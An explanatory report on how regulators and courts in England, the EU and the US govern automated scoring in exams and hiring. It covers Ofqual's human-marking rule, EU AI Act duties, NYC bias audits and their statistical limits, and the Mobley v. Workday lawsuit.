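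Secrecy about what a scorer rewards also tends to weaken over time, and unevenly. A coach who sees hundreds of results can work out much of the scoring rule, and will usually sell that knowledge to families and applicants who can afford it. Before using a scorer, its developers could tell a trial group exactly what it rewards and have trained people judge the resulting work. If scores rise but the work doesn't improve, the developers need to change the scorer, because keeping the rule secret would only delay the problem.

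## What laws and regulators require

Lawmakers and regulators control automated scoring in four main ways. England's exams regulator requires human judgement in marking. The European Union puts duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, and New York City requires audits of hiring software. American discrimination law lets people sue over unequal results, whether a person or software produced them.

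| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofqual's marking rule, England | AI may not be the sole marker | In force |
| EU ban on inferring emotions | No such systems at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since February 2025 |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Checks on data, records, human oversight, explanation | Start on 2 December 2027 |
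| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, notice to candidates | In force, weakly enforced |
| US federal discrimination law | No unjustified unequal results | In force; *Mobley v. Workday* undecided |
| California and Illinois employment rules | No discrimination through automated tools | In force since October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Notice, records, human review | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

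### England: a person must judge

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all of the about 240 organisations that award regulated qualifications in England, telling them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. In its policy paper on AI, Ofqual (2024) explains that the rules require a human judgement in marking decisions. It adds that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marks unfair, and that it prefers to be cautious when so much depends on the results.

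The rule still allows a computer program to award marks if human experts have set out exactly how it does so and it can't depart from their scheme, because Ofqual doesn't count such a program as AI. Exam boards may also use AI to check human marking. For coursework that colleges mark themselves, the awarding body City & Guilds tells assessors in *Using AI with confidence* that they remain fully accountable for their marks when they use AI tools.

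Better models could resolve concerns about accuracy, but they would not meet the requirement for human judgement. In the GCSE study published in June 2026, models agreed with examiners about as well as examiners agreed with each other. Even if every exam board repeated that result, AI could not become the sole marker unless Ofqual changed its rules or how it interprets them.

Ofqual restated its position in January 2026, when it published Williamson's working paper. In *Using AI in marking* (2026), Ofqual says AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham, argues in *Ofqual boss* (2026) that even a technically perfect system would fail if people didn't understand how it worked or who was responsible for its mistakes.

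Both pieces stress that students must be able to challenge a mark, which is harder when nobody can say how a model arrived at it. This argument is weaker for a single student, because a person can re-mark the script whether a model or an examiner marked it first, and examiners' explanations may also be rationalisations. Not knowing how a model reaches its marks is a bigger problem for finding systematic faults, since an exam board can question an examiner who misreads the mark scheme and check that examiner's other scripts.

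Williamson does not settle how much human involvement is enough. A person could mark every answer a second time or only a sample, or experts could monitor the statistics for each question. The paper states that using AI as the "primary" marker would also break the current rules. Texas's arrangement, in which the engine alone scored about 72% of answers in spring 2024, would therefore not be allowed for GCSEs.

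Williamson also argues that if people mark less, over many years fewer of them will have the expertise to notice that a model is wrong, and that examiners might start setting the kinds of question that models mark well. These are predictions, but they are a reason to keep some people marking even where a model is accurate.

### The European Union: duties on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and monitoring workers' performance. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output within the EU, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

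The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples for schools and universities. A system that proposes grades for tests is high-risk if the tests count towards a final evaluation, even though a teacher may reject the proposal. A pronunciation app that only the learner uses is not on the list of high-risk uses. A tool that looks for unusual patterns in marks a teacher has already given is on the list but exempt, provided a person investigates what it flags. The same language model could therefore be high-risk when used to suggest marks but exempt when used only to check them afterwards, a distinction close to Ofqual's.

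The European Commission's *Employment* treats a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers as high-risk if its ranking determines who gets an interview, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. In one example, people formally review the results of automated background checks, but the system counts as high-risk because the software largely determines who advances. Software that helps applicants tailor their CVs is not on the list of high-risk uses. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties would therefore apply to an employer that screens applicants with a model biased towards text it generated, but not to the chatbot an applicant used to write a résumé.

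The main duties fall partly on the provider, which develops the system, and partly on the deployer, the school or employer that uses it:

- data: the provider must use relevant and sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias
- records: the system must log its operation automatically, and the deployer must normally keep the logs for at least six months
- human oversight: a competent person must be able to interpret the output and overrule it, and the design must help that person avoid relying on it too much
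- explanation: someone who suffers from a significant decision can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were

Providers of education and employment systems check their own compliance with these duties, with no outside inspector. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, such as a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70. An applicant could also receive a truthful explanation that an interview score counted for half of the decision without learning what lowered the score.

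None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for scoring in education and employment is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The right to an explanation is in another chapter of the Act, but people probably can't use it before then either, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them start on the same day.

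The amending law also makes it easier to test AI systems for bias. Developers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions. The law extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. With better data, an employer could measure group differences more accurately than HireVue's researchers, who had to guess applicants' race from video thumbnails.

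Until the new duties start, European applicants have to rely mainly on older law. Discrimination law applies to hiring whether or not the employer uses software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, but an employer can often avoid that restriction by having a person make the decision.

#### The ban on inferring emotions

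Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as the face or voice, and apply it to recruitment as well. A call centre may not use software to detect anger in an agent's voice, but the ban doesn't cover a model that looks for angry words in a transcript.

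The ban would probably stop a school from rating pupils' enthusiasm by their tone of voice. It is less clear how the ban applies to a model that was never asked about emotion. The audio judges that preferred a happy voice only rated speech quality, so a similar model could score cheerful applicants higher even if no one used it to infer their emotions.

### New York City: audits and notice

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

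The law covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human decisions. An employer that considers the score one factor among several can decide that it doesn't need an audit, and nobody outside the company can easily check.

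The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 White applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is

$$\frac{36/100}{50/100}=0.72$$

Under federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. This rule of thumb does not account for chance. If an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 36 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.72, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. Selecting 25 of 50 and 18 of 50 gives the same ratio, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in six. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool.

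If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a larger difference among the highest-scoring candidates, who matter most when places are few. Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores 0.20 standard deviations apart, the largest gap in HireVue's data from four organisations. If scores follow bell curves, the ratio between the groups' shares is 0.85 at the median, which meets the guideline, but 0.70 among the top tenth of applicants.

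The law also omits age and disability, so an audit could not have detected the harm that the ACLU alleges in its complaint on behalf of a deaf applicant, or the age discrimination at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Fines can reach $1,500 per violation for each day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), so a single violation that lasts a year could in theory cost more than half a million dollars. But a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that enforcement was ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

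The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, three quarters of their calls never reached the right office. Applicants are also unlikely to complain when they can't see how a tool scored them or anyone else.

### Why random scores would pass

An impact ratio measures whether groups succeed at equal rates, not whether the tool chooses well. If an employer replaced the tool in the example with a lottery that gave everyone a 43% chance, the same overall selection rate as before, each group's expected rate would be 43% and the expected ratio would be 1. The lottery would have no criterion validity, because its results would be unrelated to how well people would do the job.

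With only 100 applicants in each group, the lottery would still fall below 0.80 by chance about one time in six, but with 1,000 it would almost always pass.

A lottery can even make a failing tool pass. If the employer uses the original tool for a randomly chosen half of the applicants and draws lots for the rest, the expected rates become 46.5% and 39.5%. The ratio rises from 0.72 to 0.85, even though the employer now ignores half of the information it had. Employers don't draw lots, but a tool that scores erratically has much the same effect.

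The reverse can also happen. In the Monash field experiment, women (here, everyone who wasn't a man) made up 41% of the scored applicants and 52% of the AI's top quarter, which gives men an impact ratio of about 0.64. The recruiters' top quarter gives women a ratio of about 0.85. The recruiters' selections would have met the guideline and the AI's would have failed it, although the AI's scores predicted later employment at least as well.

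Impact ratios are still useful because they show where to ask for a justification. American law works this way for race and sex. Once an applicant shows that a practice has unequal results, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary. The weakness is that employers never have to show that a tool measures anything if its results are equal.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 joined the case. They say that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

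In the AI bias lawsuit against Workday, the court first had to decide whether discrimination law could apply to the company, since it doesn't hire anyone for its customers. In July 2024, the court let the case continue on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, it allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. The law firm Proskauer explains in *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* that the court treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy, despite differences between employers. That decision was preliminary, and the court has not found that the system discriminates.

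The age claim is about disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. On 6 March 2026, the judge rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from this. Two federal appeals courts have read the law the way Workday does, as HR Dive notes, but their rulings don't bind the California court.

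The same ruling removed one applicant's disability claim because the complaint didn't allege that Workday's tools could detect that person's cancer and asthma. The employment lawyer Bussing thinks the ruling changed little (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

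More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that employers make the decisions. It also says the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday and others handed over doesn't include it. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

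According to Workday, applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features were harmless, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

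The same figures suggest that many frequent applicants did encounter the software. About 18% of these employers had switched a feature on. If applications were spread evenly among them, someone who applied to 20 would have about a 98% chance of applying to at least one that had it on. But the employer may not have used the feature for that job, and a high probability that the AI scored someone doesn't prove that the score caused their rejection.

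The case shows how difficult it is for applicants to prove discrimination by a tool they can't see. They need to know who was scored, how old those people were and what employers did with the scores. Laws that require record-keeping would help applicants, even if no regulator looked at the records.

Private lawsuits and state law matter more than federal enforcement because federal agencies are unlikely to bring disparate impact cases over employers' use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law. Even before that, the EEOC had never brought a case over an employer's use of AI, although it had filed a brief supporting Mobley in his suit against Workday,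 according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

### State rules

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They don't require employers to test the tools for bias, but whether an employer did so, and how well, can count for or against the employer in court.

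Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating. The state also requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. An older Illinois law requires an applicant's consent before AI analyses a video interview.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement, SB 26-189, removes this duty. The new law also drops the requirement for yearly impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

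Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one that mainly requires notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. These duties apply when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

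Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. That rules out blaming the software, which Workday's customers might want to do if the court decides that Workday isn't responsible.

### Which errors each design would catch

The rules apply in different places and to different kinds of scoring, but we can ask how each would have dealt with errors from the earlier cases.

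| Error | A person must judge | High-risk duties | Bias audit | Liability for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Yes, if a person marks every script | Perhaps, and records help to trace it | No | Only if it hits one group harder |
| Compressed marks | Yes, if the person marks independently | Only if accuracy tests look for it | No | Rarely |
| Dialect bias | Only if the person doesn't share it | Perhaps | Only if it clearly lowers a group's rate | Only if it clearly lowers a group's rate |
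| Deferential reviewers | No | Partly | No, but it may catch the biased tool | Yes, if the final results are unequal |

A person marking the Massachusetts essay that wrongly got zero would almost certainly have noticed the error. An impact ratio would not have shown the fault, because it was rare and had no known connection with race or sex. The AI Act would require the maker to keep monitoring its system after selling it, and the logs would help to find other pupils affected by the same fault, but someone would probably still have to notice the first wrong score.

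Compressing marks toward the middle of the scale doesn't by itself change their order, so it can't affect an audit that counts scores above the median, but a strong student can still lose a First because of it. A lecturer would be more likely to notice this if they marked the essay before seeing the model's mark.

A group average can hide dialect bias. Suppose an employer's tool selects 50% of White applicants, 50% of Black applicants who write in standard English, and 20% of Black applicants who write in African American English. If a fifth of Black applicants write in African American English, the selection rate for all Black applicants is $0.8\times50+0.2\times20$, or 44%, and the impact ratio is 0.88. The tool meets the guideline, although applicants who write in African American English have less than half the chance of everyone else. A counterfactual test would reveal this disparity,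 but none of the four designs clearly requires one. The EU's duty to examine data for bias could lead a careful provider to run one.

A rule that only requires a human to make the decision doesn't prevent bias if that person follows a biased recommendation. In the Washington experiment on résumés, an audit of the moderately biased recommendations would have detected the tool's bias, since its impact ratio was about 0.71, but not the reviewers' failure to correct it. The AI Act requires designers to address over-reliance, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation. A court that looks at final results doesn't need to determine whether the software or the recruiter caused them.

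### Cost, delay and human error

Requiring a person to judge every piece of work costs the most. Texas defends its scoring engine mainly by citing cost and speed. Williamson acknowledges that it is hard to add human review without losing the savings that made AI attractive. England already pays examiners to mark its exams, so its rule mostly keeps it from saving money, but the same rule would add a large expense in Texas.

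Requiring a human examiner doesn't guarantee a more accurate mark. In GCSE English, the best model agreed with examiners more closely than they agreed with each other. If a model is more accurate than a single examiner, the rule will leave some students with less accurate marks. The best argument for the rule is that a model can repeat the same error in every script, while different examiners' errors partly cancel out. But that is a stronger reason to have models and examiners check each other than to exclude AI.

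Local Law 144 requires employers to pay for an audit of their hiring software but not of their recruiters, who may be just as biased. Some employers could therefore go back to human screening, which might be worse. Liability for outcomes avoids this problem because it applies whether people or software do the screening.

Lawsuits have the disadvantage of being slow. When the judge hears Workday's requests in March 2027, four years will have passed since Mobley sued, with no decision on whether the software discriminates. An employer may have replaced the tool several times by then. Rejected applicants have had to find other work, and money can't fully compensate them for the effect on their careers.

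The EU had better reasons for the delay than lobbying. According to Regulation 2026/1744, the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the bodies to oversee the rules. Without standards, a company selling interview software would have had to guess what level of accuracy or which bias test was enough. But schools and employers could keep using these systems in the meantime. People scored before December 2027 will have none of the new protections, and the Act largely exempts systems already on the market by then unless their makers significantly change the design.

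### What professional testing standards add

Testing specialists ask for evidence that a score means what its users think it means, which most of these laws don't require. The main American standards, which three professional associations published in 2014, cover automated scoring of complex answers. Under these standards, test makers should document what answers at each score level look like, give theoretical and empirical grounds for the scoring method, monitor the scoring, and correct any systematic error.

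In 2023, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology published recommendations for AI-based hiring assessments. Scores should be fair, relate clearly to the job, predict performance and stay consistent when a person retakes the assessment. Developers should document their decisions well enough for someone else to check them. A hiring lottery that passes an impact-ratio test, which compares selection rates between groups, would still fail on job relevance, prediction and consistency.

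Williamson adds that the evidence should get stronger as the stakes rise and as AI has more influence on the result. A model that only flags odd marks for a person to review needs less evidence than one that decides the final mark. Good results in one qualification don't guarantee good results in another with different students and questions. Ofqual's rules come closer to this approach than the other laws because they require exam boards to apply marking criteria accurately and consistently, whoever does the marking.

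No inspectors enforce professional standards, so a supplier can ignore them if its customers don't ask for compliance. American courts give the standards some force, because an employer that has to justify unequal results will usually rely on a validation study. An exam board or employer can also write the standards into its contract with the supplier. The contract could require evidence from similar candidates before first use, scores broken down by group, and new tests whenever the supplier changes the model.
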